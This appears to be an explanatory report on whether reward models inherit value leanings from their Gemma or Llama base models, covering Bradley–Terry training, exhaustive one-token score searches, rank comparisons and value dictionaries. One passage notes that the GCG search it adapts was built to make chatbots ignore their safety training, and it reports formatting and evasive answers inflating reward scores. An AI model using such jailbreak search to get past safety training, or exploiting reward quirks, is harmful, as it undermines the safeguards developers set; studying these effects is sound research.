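# Measuring value and bias profiles of reward models against their base models

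## What a reward model takes from its base model, and why the two are hard to compare

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for answers that people like better. Developers mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots. RLHF needs scores for far more answers than people could read, so developers train a reward model on a limited number of human judgements and use it to score the rest.

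Developers usually build a reward model by converting an existing language model, which has already learned from an enormous amount of text and may have picked up a leaning towards some values over others. Whether that leaning survives the conversion is an empirical question, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to answer it. The paper reports that reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of open models, rank value-laden words differently from reward models built on Google's Gemma. This result took some effort to establish because the conversion keeps some parts of the base model and discards others.

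### From pretrained model to reward model

The starting point is a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in ordinary text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the limits of this with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often appear in lists. Developers then train the model further on requests paired with good answers. This training still uses next-token prediction but scores the model only on the tokens of the answer. The resulting instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

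A reward model usually starts from an instruction-tuned checkpoint. The reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, started from one and learned from comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Current practice is often similar. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model that starts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters.

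Many engineers, Lambert among them, use "base model" to mean the pretrained model. In research on reward models, and in this report, it means the model that supplied the starting weights, which is usually instruction-tuned. The distinction matters when tracing the source of a leaning. If a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct has one, it could come from Meta's pretraining text or from the instruction and preference training that Meta added later.

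The conversion itself is a small operation. A language model consists of a large body and a comparatively simple output layer, called the head. The body turns the text so far into a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. The head turns that list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers copy the body, discard the head and attach a new one that returns a single number:

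r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, h is the hidden state at the answer's last token, w is a list of weights with one for each number in h, and b is a constant. *CRISP* (2026) trains reward models to judge cultural propriety. Its new head starts from random weights and has an unbounded output, and training adjusts the head and the whole body together.

Other developers train less of the body. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning algorithms, freezes a copy of Llama 3.2 1B and trains only a new head of about a million parameters. That model's hidden state has 2,048 entries, so the plain linear head described above would have had 2,049 parameters, compared with roughly a billion copied ones.

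A reward model is almost entirely its base model by parameter count, but that doesn't show that it has the base model's values. Before training, the head is random, so any ranking of "love" above "freedom" is arbitrary. The reward model does already have a representation in which some answers sit close together and others far apart. Training must turn this into an ordering, and some orderings will be easier to reach from a given representation than others. If the body is frozen, the head can only use distinctions that the base model already makes. Developers who train the body too can in principle undo anything inherited from the base model, given enough data of the right sort.

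### What training on preference pairs fixes

The data consist of preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Nearly all scalar reward models learn from them through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that item A beats item B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strengths are exponentials of the scores, this becomes

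P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the loss for a pair in which people chose A is

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out, this is logistic regression on differences in reward.

In an invented example, a user asks whether to accept a better-paid job in a distant city. Answer A focuses on the career the user could build, answer B focuses on the friends and family who would stay behind, and the annotator chose A. The reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model's probability for the annotator's choice is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69 and the loss is about 0.37. If both answers had scored the same, the probability would have been 0.5 and the loss log 2, or about 0.693. If the scores had been swapped, the loss would have been about 1.17.

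How much a pair changes the weights depends on 1 − σ(difference), the probability that the model still gives to the wrong outcome. For the scores above, that is 0.31. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the effect as largest when the two answers score about the same, but its formula gives 0.5 for a tie and more than that when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round (0.69 for the swapped scores). Training therefore works against a leaning that contradicts the labels, but it can do so directly only where the data contain pairs in which the preferred answer depends on the value in question. If few prompts set career against family, training will do little to change whichever ordering of the two the reward model took most easily from its base model. This is a plausible way for a reward model to inherit values, but it has not been demonstrated.

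Because the formula uses only the difference between the two scores, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If 100 were added to both scores, making them 101.2 and 100.4, the probability and the loss would not change. The added constant could even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, since both answers in a pair share a prompt. Scores of 1.2 on one prompt and 0.9 on another therefore can't show which answer is better.

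Doubling both scores, however, raises the difference to 1.6 and lowers the loss to 0.18. Within one training run, the size of a difference therefore reflects how confidently the model predicts the label. But it also depends on how consistent the labels were and on how long and how aggressively the developers trained the model. On pairs that a model already orders correctly, stretching the scale always lowers the loss further. Two reward models can therefore rank all answers in the same order but spread their scores over quite different ranges, which makes the unit of the scale practically arbitrary for comparisons between models.

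An inherited leaning matters because reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The algorithm makes those answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In Christian and colleagues' idealised solution, the final probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(β·r), where r is the reward score and β sets how much it counts. With β at 1, the gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds of the career answer over the family answer by about 2.2, whether the gap came from the annotators or from the base model.

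### Why nobody can simply subtract

A base model's probabilities and a reward model's scores are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a direct measure of what the reward model inherited. The base model's probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and must sum to 1 over the vocabulary, so one token can gain only if others lose. A reward model scores each answer separately, on an unbounded scale with an arbitrary zero point.

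They also measure different things, since a probable answer needn't be a good one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tried reading values from the probabilities of fine-tuned language models and mostly got common tokens such as "The" and "A". Those are likely openings for a reply, and they carry no information about what the model favours. (A ratio of two language models' probabilities can serve as an implicit reward, which avoids part of the problem, but it needs a second language model.)

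Comparing the reward model before and after training doesn't help either, because its new head is random before training and the base model's head, which could have supplied probabilities, has been removed.

Even two reward models' scores can't be subtracted directly, because each model has its own zero and unit. Researchers work around this in several ways. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a study of language bias in automatic evaluators, standardises the scores within each reward model before reporting averages. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses one shared reward model whenever it compares several language models. Christian and colleagues mostly use ranks: they sort words by score and check how high the words for a given value appear. Shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change the ranks, but ranks discard the distances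 between scores. Comparing ranks across models also requires a common list of words, because the Gemma vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and the Llama 3 vocabulary about 128,000.

### Three comparisons that get round the problem

**Grouping reward models by base model.** The easiest approach is to collect finished reward models, group them by base model, and test whether the groups differ. Christian and colleagues did this with ten models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. One advantage is that people already use these models, so any difference between the groups exists in practice.

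Comparing the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models gives only weak evidence that the base model causes their differences, because the groups differ in other ways too. Four of the ten models started from Gemma 2 and six from some version of Llama 3. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion, so size could explain a difference between the groups. The ten models also aren't independent, since only five developers made them and a developer can use the same practices and data for several models.

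Comparison is easier when the same developer has built on both families, as three of these developers did. One of them, Ray2333, released a Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama-based one with 3 billion, which removes most of the difference in size. Similarly, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) studies five reward models, including three from Skywork that share a training pipeline but started from different Llama and Qwen models. Differences within such a set are much more likely to come from the base model, though researchers still depend on what the developer chose to keep constant.

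To relate a reward model to its own base model, researchers give both models the same answers and check whether the answers that the base model assigns high probability also get high scores from the reward model. A correlation coefficient doesn't require a common unit, so it doesn't matter that one model produces probabilities and the other produces scores. This method also doesn't require a matching reward model from another family.

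A reward model's scores can correlate with a base model's probabilities without the reward model having inherited anything from it. A competent language model gives sensible answers a higher probability than nonsense, and a competent reward model gives them higher scores, even if the two have no common ancestor. Word frequency can also produce a correlation, because language models generally favour common words and Christian and colleagues (2025) found that reward models overvalue them.

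Fein and colleagues correct for what language models have in common by measuring how much more likely an answer is under one model than under a panel of others. After this correction, the correlations with reward average only about 0.1 in absolute value. That average covers ten language models, not just each reward model's own ancestor, because the study tested whether reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models. Without such a correction, a correlation shows that a reward model resembles a language model but gives little evidence that the resemblance comes from descent. The correction would also remove any leaning that all the language models share.

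**Training new reward models on different base models.** The strongest evidence on whether the base model causes differences between reward models comes from training a reward model on each of two base models, using the same preference pairs and settings. Christian and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B IT ("IT" for instruction-tuned). Both went through two epochs of Bradley–Terry training with the same learning rate, batch size and configuration of low-rank adaptation, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the full body of the model. Because the same team trained both reward models on the same data with the same recipe, none of these factors can explain a difference between them. The researchers also saved checkpoints during training to see whether the difference shrank.

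The experiment isolates the effect of the base model as a whole. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B IT differ in pretraining text, instruction tuning, architecture, vocabulary and size, and a gap between their reward models could come from any of these. The same training settings may also affect the two models differently. For example, the same learning rate may move one network further from its starting point than the other. Because the experiment uses only one model from each family, its result applies only to those two models until someone repeats it with others.

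Comparing reward models built on different versions of the same pretrained model can partly separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on a range of base models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and models from the Tulu 3 8B series, an open alternative from the Allen Institute for AI. Both descend from the same pretrained Llama, so any difference between their reward models must come from the later training. The team found differences in performance and concluded that abilities acquired after pretraining carry over to the reward model. They also saw the base model's influence in mathematics, where reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, itself strong at the subject, beat Llama-based reward models ten times their size. These results concern skill, which a benchmark can score as right or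 wrong. Making the same comparison for values requires a way to find out which answers a reward model scores higher when there is no correct answer.

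## Scoring every one-word answer with a reward model

Christian and colleagues (2025) studied what a reward model favours by scoring every possible one-token answer, a method they call exhaustive token search. The one-token limit makes it feasible to score every answer, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a researcher thinks to test. Their later work on inherited values builds on this method.

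### How the search works

The researchers use questions that invite a short, clearly positive or negative answer. Their main one is "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They give the reward model the question as a user's message and a single token as the whole reply, then record the score. They repeat this for every token in the vocabulary and sort the tokens by score. One question takes about 256,000 runs on a Gemma-based reward model and about 128,000 on one based on Llama 3.

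Two-token answers are already out of reach. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion of them, so the search would take 256,000 times as long.

Because the search covers the whole vocabulary, it needs no random sampling and can find answers that nobody would have thought to test. For example, one Gemma-based model gives a very high score to "sonder", a word that the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. But much of the vocabulary, including word fragments, computer code, emoji and blank space, isn't a sensible answer to anything. Many words also appear several times, since "love", "Love" and "LOVE" are different tokens and each usually has a second version with a leading space.

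Christian and colleagues ran the search on the ten reward models described earlier. Nine of them ranked in the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

The best-known result concerns two reward models by Ray2333, one built on Gemma 2 2B and the other on Llama 3.2 3B. Both were trained on the same preference data (Christian et al., 2026). The table below shows the highest-scoring words for the "greatest thing" question, from the token lists in Christian et al. (2025). It merges different spellings of a word and gives the highest score among them.

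| Place | Gemma-based model | Score | Llama-based model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | love | 4.594 | freedom | 3.359 |
| 2 | felicity | 4.469 | love | 3.250 |
| 3 | sonder | 4.219 | life | 3.203 |
| 4 | wonder | 4.188 | connection | 2.969 |
| 5 | hope | 4.156 | imagination | 2.844 |
| 6 | bliss | 3.922 | opportunity | 2.641 |
| 7 | joy | 3.922 | unity | 2.438 |
| 8 | miraculous | 3.875 | loyalty | 2.359 |
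| 9 | miracle | 3.859 | discovery | 2.266 |

Christian and colleagues describe the Llama-based list as more individualistic and active, and the Gemma-based list as more emotional and interdependent. This reading depends partly on which words one picks out. "Connection", "unity" and "loyalty" are on the Llama-based list too, and apart from "love" the Gemma-based list mostly names feelings that a person could have alone. (The 2026 paper replaces this kind of reading with word lists that psychologists have sorted by value.)

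The gap between the two top words is also small. In the Llama-based model, "freedom" scores 0.109 higher than "LOVE", which corresponds to a 53% chance under the Bradley–Terry formula that a person would choose "freedom". Writing "LOVE" in lower case reduces its score by 0.969 to 2.281, a drop about nine times as large as the gap between "freedom" and "LOVE".

The contrast between these two models' top tokens is sharper than the split across all ten reward models. Of the six Llama-based models, only the one compared here has "freedom" at the top. Four have some spelling of "love" there, including a third model from Ray2333, built on Llama 3 8B, and the remaining one has "LIFE". The families still differ somewhat. "Freedom" is among the twenty highest tokens of three Llama-based models and of no Gemma-based model.

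Ray2333's training method may also have widened the gap. It keeps the base model's language head and adds a penalty that preserves the model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think this method could conceivably preserve more of the base model's leanings than ordinary Bradley–Terry training does.

The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring tokens are mostly slurs, obscenities and words for violence, with scores down to −9.625. The Llama-based model's are mostly fragments of code. Its lowest is ".assertFalse" at −11.438, though "homosexuals" (−11.312) and "jihadists" (−11.062) come next. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness left stronger traces in the Gemma-based model and training for helpfulness in the Llama-based one. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that both models learned from the same preference data.

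Part of the difference comes from the vocabularies. When the researchers keep only the tokens that Gemma and Llama share, ".assertFalse" and similar fragments drop out of the Llama-based list. Words for violence and for minority groups replace many of them, and "homosexual" becomes the lowest-ranked token.

A token's score reflects how acceptable it is as a reply, which depends only partly on the worth of the thing it names. If a low score on the "best thing" question meant only that a word names something bad, the word should score well on "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?", but some words score poorly on both. When the researchers add up each shared token's scores for the two questions, "homosexual" has the lowest total in Ray2333's smaller Llama-based model and "Jews" has the lowest in the Gemma-based one. The researchers' explanation is that the names of minority groups appear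 disproportionately often in the rejected answers of preference data, so the reward model learns to mark down replies that mention them, whatever the question. Evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible" score well on both questions.

### Why researchers use ranks

Each reward model has its own zero and unit, and the ten models show how much this matters in practice. The figures below describe the scores for the "greatest thing" question over the tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share.

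| Developer | Base model | Mean | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nicolinho | Gemma 2 27B | 1.876 | 0.193 | 0.437 |
| Skywork (v0.2) | Gemma 2 27B | −9.274 | 1.017 | 0.071 |
| Skywork (first version) | Gemma 2 27B | −30.422 | 11.991 | 0.878 |
| Ray2333 | Gemma 2 2B | −5.279 | 1.957 | 1.457 |
| Skywork (v0.2) | Llama 3.1 8B | −18.699 | 5.716 | 1.117 |
| nicolinho | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.613 | 9.558 | 1.133 |
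| LxzGordon | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.137 | 0.034 | 1.763 |
| Ray2333 | Llama 3 8B | −14.239 | 0.781 | 0.504 |
| Ray2333 | Llama 3.2 3B | −6.777 | 2.597 | 1.672 |
| RLHFlow | Llama 3 8B | 0.031 | <0.001 | 1.055 |

Nicolinho's Llama-based model gives an average token 16.6, while Ray2333's smaller Llama-based model gives its highest-scoring token 3.4. The base model doesn't explain differences of this size, because Skywork's two Gemma-based models share a developer, base model and number of parameters, yet their means are 21 points apart and one variance is almost twelve times the other. The unit of the scores matters just as much as their zero point. The gap of 0.109 between "freedom" and "LOVE" is tiny in Ray2333's model, but in RLHFlow's it would be more than three standard deviations.

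One remedy is to subtract each model's mean and divide by its standard deviation. On that scale, "LOVE" scores 7.1 in Ray2333's Gemma-based model and "freedom" scores 6.3 in the smaller Llama-based one. But the distributions also differ in shape. All ten have a positive skew, meaning that most tokens score low and a few score much higher, but the skew ranges from almost zero to 1.763. The same standardised score can therefore be exceptional in one model and fairly ordinary in another, a problem that using ranks avoids.

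Ranking tokens discards the distances between their scores. In Ray2333's Gemma-based model, the first and third tokens are 0.125 points apart. If the scores of the roughly 85,000 shared tokens followed a bell curve, the same difference would span about 3,000 places near the middle of the list. A large shift in rank can therefore come from a negligible change in score, and a small shift near the top can come from a substantial one.

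This limits what we can learn about training from ranks. Reinforcement learning responds to the size of score differences, so two reward models with identical rankings could push a language model towards "freedom" with very different strength. Ranks also depend on which tokens are on the list, as the disappearance of ".assertFalse" showed.

### Common words score higher

One result of the token search may reflect the base model's influence, and it doesn't depend on comparing Gemma with Llama. Christian and colleagues took word frequencies from a reference work on written and spoken English and tested whether common words get higher scores. They found a statistically significant effect in all ten models for the "best thing" question, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst".

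Positive words may be more common in English than negative ones, which would produce the effect for "best" and "greatest". So the researchers controlled for sentiment, using expert ratings of how positive or negative each word is. With this control, the number of models with a significant effect fell from ten to two for "best" and from eight to five for "greatest", but rose from seven to eight for "worst".

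The researchers suspect leakage from the base model, which learned how common words are in order to predict text. If the reward model keeps some of that information, common words could score higher than they should. A reward model is supposed to score the quality of an answer, and how often people use a word has little to do with whether it names the best or worst thing ever.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Controlling for sentiment removes most of the significant results for "best", although some of that drop may have come from having fewer words, since the analysis can include only words with a sentiment rating. Counts of significant results also don't measure the size of the effect. The preference data could be another source of the effect. If people tend to choose plainly worded answers, a reward model would learn to favour common words whatever its base model. Separating these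 explanations would require checking whether the scores follow the base model's own probabilities more closely than they follow general word frequency.

Even if leakage is real, it doesn't by itself explain why "freedom" does better in one model than in another. A word is equally common in English whichever model scores it, so a bias towards common words can explain the difference only if it is stronger in one model.

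### Agreement with people

The token search compares reward models with one another, but reward models are meant to stand in for human preferences. To compare them with human preferences, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia with the question "Which do you rank higher?" The site turns the choices into ratings with the Elo system used to rank chess players. The researchers collected about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users over some 7,500 items.

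They then had the ten reward models score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" They used a fixed list instead of a full token search because many items are phrases, such as "Sliced bread" or "Freedom of the press".

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of item pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking (range 0.22 to 0.39) and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model and the human ranking agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs, and two reward models agreed on about 78%.

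The models ranked some answers very differently from people. "Universe" came first among people but averaged 320th among the models. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th among people and 5,913th among the models, and "Black people" ranked about 203rd and 6,591st, which fits the earlier finding about minority groups. The models also differed from one another. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, while Ray2333's larger Llama-based model ranked "Sports bra" first.

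The tau that a perfect stand-in for human judgement would reach is unknown, so 0.29 can't be read as a grade out of 1. The researchers had no data on individual users, so they couldn't work out how well two groups of people would have agreed with each other, which they would need to know to estimate that maximum. The website's users are also volunteers who don't represent any wider population, they see pictures that the reward models don't, and ranking one thing "higher" than another isn't quite the same as calling it the greatest. The ratings are uneven too, since "Evolution" appeared in 3,195 comparisons and some items in only six.

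The higher agreement between reward models could also have several causes, since many of them share a base model or a developer and all ten did well on the same benchmark. A regression in the same paper, meant to separate these influences, suggests that the base model plays some role.

### Whether longer answers give the same result

Exhaustive token search uses reward models to score single words, although developers normally train them on whole replies and use them to score whole replies. The search's questions do ask for one word, so a one-word answer is an appropriate reply, but how a model ranks "freedom" and "love" in this unusual setting may not carry over to how it scores a paragraph of advice about a job offer.

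Christian and colleagues responded by adapting an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to search for longer answers with the highest or lowest reward scores. Other researchers had designed GCG to find text that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary string of tokens and keeps its length fixed. It picks promising token swaps using the gradient, which indicates how small changes in the input would affect the score. It then tries those swaps and repeats the process from the resulting string.

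The searches for two- and three-token answers used Ray2333's Gemma-based model. For the "greatest thing" question, the best results were "LIFE" and "LOVE" with asterisks that mark bold type, at 9.445 and 9.047. The same themes appear in the one-token list, but with much lower scores. A few formatting characters raised "LOVE" by more than four points, whereas the 22 best single tokens all lie within 0.74 points of each other. "LIFE" wasn't among those 22, but with formatting it scored higher than "LOVE". Formatting can evidently affect the score more than the choice of value does, and it may change which value ranks first.

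For longer answers, the researchers dropped the words "in one word". One search for the best thing ever ended in an ungrammatical string that includes "authentic Love" and "Cheers friend!" and scores 9.680. Another started from a statement that the question is subjective and ended in a garbled version of it that scores 9.336. Strings of code scored lowest, down to −16.969. As in the one-token search, evasive answers scored high for both "best" and "worst".

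These searches make it less likely that the general patterns are an accident of one-token answers. They provide much less evidence about inherited values, because the short searches covered only a Gemma-based model and so can't show whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" persists in longer answers. GCG also doesn't check every possibility, and its result can depend on its starting point. Most importantly, its results are no closer to real use than single words are, because people don't write strings like these and a chatbot would rarely produce them. The EloEverything items are at least ordinary phrases, and all ten models scored them, but they average only about two words.

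Christian and colleagues (2026) describe the GCG results as "preliminary evidence" that the single-token findings extend to longer answers. They also got consistent results when they increased the number of questions from three to 54, so the findings don't depend on one particular wording. But the new questions still call for very short answers. A direct test would compare how Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models rank full-length replies to ordinary requests, written in pairs that differ only in the value they favour.

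## Turning word scores into a value profile

To avoid judging a reward model by a few striking words, Christian and colleagues use value dictionaries, in which psychologists have sorted words by the value each expresses. The model's value profile consists of the typical rank it gives the words in each category.

### How psychologists build a value dictionary

Psychologists developed these dictionaries to study human writing. The standard software, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), looks up each word of a text in a dictionary and reports how much of the text falls into each category. This is useful because people's word choice can reveal something about them. For example, *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method* (Nicolas, Bai and Fiske) cites research showing that people of higher status tend to use "we" more often than "I".

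The "Big Two" are agency, which covers individual goals and achievement, and communion, which covers relationships with others. In *The big two dictionaries*, Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019) built and tested a dictionary for each. According to *The Big Two*, an unsigned set of slides about their paper, six to eight trained judges proposed words, checked the lists' statistical properties and then revised the lists, ending up with 192 entries for agency and 184 for communion.

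The team then tested whether the dictionaries measure what they should. Both overlapped with related LIWC categories, such as achievement for agency and affiliation for communion, and had little or nothing in common with unrelated ones. Next, the researchers used news articles to estimate how close in meaning 42 professions were to the dictionary words, and the results corresponded to competence and warmth ratings of those professions by 116 American adults. Finally, they found that job advertisements contained more agency words than communion words for male-dominated jobs, and more communion words than agency words for female-dominated jobs.

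The other dictionary is the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2 (MFD2). It is based on a theory that people in all cultures share five moral intuitions, or "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). The original dictionary had 324 words and the second version has 2,014, according to *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024). Jeremy Frimer and his colleagues built the second version by starting with lists written by experts and using a word embedding to find words with similar uses, according to *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023). Each foundation has a list of "virtue" words and a list of "vice" words.

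The table shows examples from both dictionaries. The MFD2 words come from *Secret Keepers* (2024), a study of how language models affect the traces of personality in writing.

| Dimension | Dictionary | Sample words | Sample vice words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Big Two | freedom, success, ability | none |
| Communion | Big Two | love, support, friendship | none |
| Authority | MFD2 | respect, obey, honor | disrespect, disobey, chaos |
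| Care | MFD2 | compassion, generosity, pity | harm, threatens, injured |
| Fairness | MFD2 | fairness, justice, equality | cheat, unjust, unequal |
| Loyalty | MFD2 | loyalty, allegiance, follower | disloyal, treason, enemy |
| Sanctity | MFD2 | sacred, wholesome, divine | sin, defiled, contaminate |

Christian and colleagues focus on the virtue words to keep the analysis manageable. This avoids at least one weak category, since according to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), the vice words for care did not correlate significantly with the care foundation. But it also loses a useful check. If a reward model ranks "obey" highly as the best thing because it favours authority, it should also rank "disobey" highly as the worst thing.

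### From dictionary entries to a word list

Many entries in the Big Two dictionary are stems, such as "achiev*", which covers "achieve", "achiever" and "achievement". Stems work well for counting words in a text, but a reward model needs a complete word to score. Automatic completion produced too many mistakes, such as "winter" and "wing" for "win*", so Christian and colleagues completed the stems by hand. This gave them 963 words, of which 162 are nouns.

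Choices like these can affect the result. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings*, which compared tools that check job advertisements for gendered language, found that different ways of matching texts to lists of words and stems can give significantly different results. Christian and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers can test a different set of completions.

The researchers used only the nouns for the ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, mainly to save computing time. Each word needs a separate run for each question, so 162 nouns and 54 questions take 8,748 runs per model, while all 963 words would take about 52,000. Nouns also suit a question about the greatest "thing", but they may not be the best words for measuring agency. *Verbs are associated with agency* (Pietraszkiewicz and Formanowicz, 2023) presents evidence that language expresses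 agency partly through verbs. But using only nouns probably doesn't create the contrast between Llama and Gemma. Christian and colleagues found the same trends when they applied the full list, including verbs and adjectives, to their earlier token search, although with only two questions they had too little data for a significance test.

A reward model can score a word made of several tokens, but an exhaustive token search and a comparison of two language models' next-token probabilities cover only single tokens. For such comparisons, the researchers keep only words that are single tokens in both the Gemma and Llama vocabularies. In lower case, 82 of the 162 nouns meet this condition.

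The paper's word counts appear inconsistent. For the ten-model analysis, the main text reports 263 Big Two words, but the appendix reports the 162 nouns. The main text also reports 2,040 words for MFD2, although the whole dictionary has only 2,014 and the appendix describes a focus on virtue words. Extra word forms could explain both differences, but the paper doesn't mention any. The exact ranks depend on the word list, so anyone repeating the study would first need to find out which words were used. A discrepancy of this size is unlikely to reverse a large difference between models, since all ten scored the same words.

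### Why the researchers also ask for the worst thing

Christian and colleagues used 54 questions, 27 positive and 27 negative. Each positive question combines one of three adjectives ("greatest", "best" or "most good"), one of three endings ("ever", "of all time" or "in the world") and one of three ways of asking for a one-word answer. The negative questions have the same structure but use "worst", "most terrible" and "most bad". All 54 are variations on two questions, so they don't test whether the same values appear when a user asks about work, family or politics.

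For each model and question, the researchers rank the words by score and take the median rank in each category. The median is the middle value, so one word ranked very high or very low has little effect on it. Ten models, 54 questions and two categories give 1,080 medians for the Big Two.

A value can get a good median rank on the positive questions because the model favours it, or because the model gives certain words high scores whatever the question. The second may happen because the words are common or resemble answers that annotators preferred. The negative questions help to separate these explanations. A model that favours relationships should rank "love" high as the best thing and low as the worst thing, while a model that scores the word high regardless of the question should rank it high both times.

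In this invented example, two reward models each rank six words twice, once as the best thing and once as the worst thing. Rank 1 is the highest score.

| Word | Category | Model A, best | Model A, worst | Model B, best | Model B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | communion | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| family | communion | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| freedom | agency | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| friends | communion | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
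| success | agency | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| skills | agency | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| **Median** | communion | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Median** | agency | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The two models give identical results on the positive question, ranking communion three places above agency. On the negative question, model B still ranks communion three places above agency, but model A ranks it one place below, so only model A behaves as if it values communion.

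Suppose that communion's lead has two parts: a part v that comes from the model's values and changes sign with the question, and a part l that comes from a general liking for the words and stays the same. Then

lead on "best" = l + v

lead on "worst" = l − v

so v is half the difference between the two leads and l is half their sum. In model A, v = (3 − (−1)) / 2 = 2 and l = (3 + (−1)) / 2 = 1. In model B, v = 0 and l = 3.

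Christian and colleagues apply the same logic to the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based models. The two families rank agency and communion words differently, and this difference reverses with the framing of the question, as a difference in values should. Among the moral foundations, only care shows a clear reversal. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity point the same way under both framings, so in the formula l is larger than v for those three. The families may still differ in values there, but a general liking for the words outweighs that difference.

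The control assumes that values affect the scores for both questions equally, which may not hold. Words like "love" and "success" are all poor answers to a question about the worst thing ever, so their order may be largely arbitrary, or it may depend on how much the word "worst" affects the scores. If that word has little effect on a model's scores, the model would look like model B even if it did value communion.

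A reversal can also reflect sentiment rather than values. If the communion words are on average more positive than the agency words, a model that responds strongly to positive language will rank them high when asked for the best thing and low when asked for the worst, even if it does not favour relationships in particular. Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment in their earlier work on word frequency, and the same correction would be useful here.

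If the list contains only agency and communion words, moving agency words up moves communion words down. Finding that Llama-based models rank agency higher is then largely the same result as finding that Gemma-based models rank communion higher, so the two aren't separate pieces of evidence.

### Whether a dictionary for texts works for answers

The validation studies tested how well the dictionaries describe texts that people wrote. Ranking one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever is a different task, and in one respect an easier one, because there is less context to misread. In longer texts, a program that counts words can't detect irony or tell a "strong man" from a "strong wind", to use an example from *The Big Two*. It can also give too much weight to a single word. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* describes a 140-word post that counts as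 expressing authority because the word "refuse" appears in it once.

But the psychologists validated word counts, not median ranks. Common words contribute most to a word count because every use is counted, whereas a median rank gives every word on the list equal weight, so "volunteers" matters as much as "love". A dictionary could measure communion well in job advertisements because a few common words make up most of the count, and still contain many words that are weak evidence of what a reward model values.

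The labels can also be misleading. MFD2 lists "respect" and "honor" under authority, but someone who names respect as the greatest thing in the world may be thinking of equal treatment rather than obedience. *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* objects that a small group of experts wrote the original dictionary, which may not reflect how most people use moral words, and that each word is either in a category or out of it. Results can also depend on the dictionary. Wang and Inbar report that when Frimer compared the moral language of liberals and conservatives in political texts, the differences were inconsistent and varied with the dictionary used.

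These objections weaken a description of a single reward model more than a comparison between reward models. If Llama-based models consistently rank a fixed list of words higher than Gemma-based models do, that difference exists whatever the list is called, but it is uncertain whether "authority" is the right name for it. One way to test the name would be to have people rank the same words in answer to the same questions, then check whether those who place more importance on authority in a questionnaire also rank the authority words higher.

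### Profiles from opinion surveys

Researchers can also build a profile from questions that people have already answered. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) does this for seven open reward models, using 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. One question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years, with four options from "Definitely happen" to "Definitely not happen".

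The reward model receives the question, the list of options and one option as the answer, and returns a score. Elle repeats this for every option and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

share of option c = e^(r(q, c)) / (sum of e^(r(q, c′)) over all options c′)

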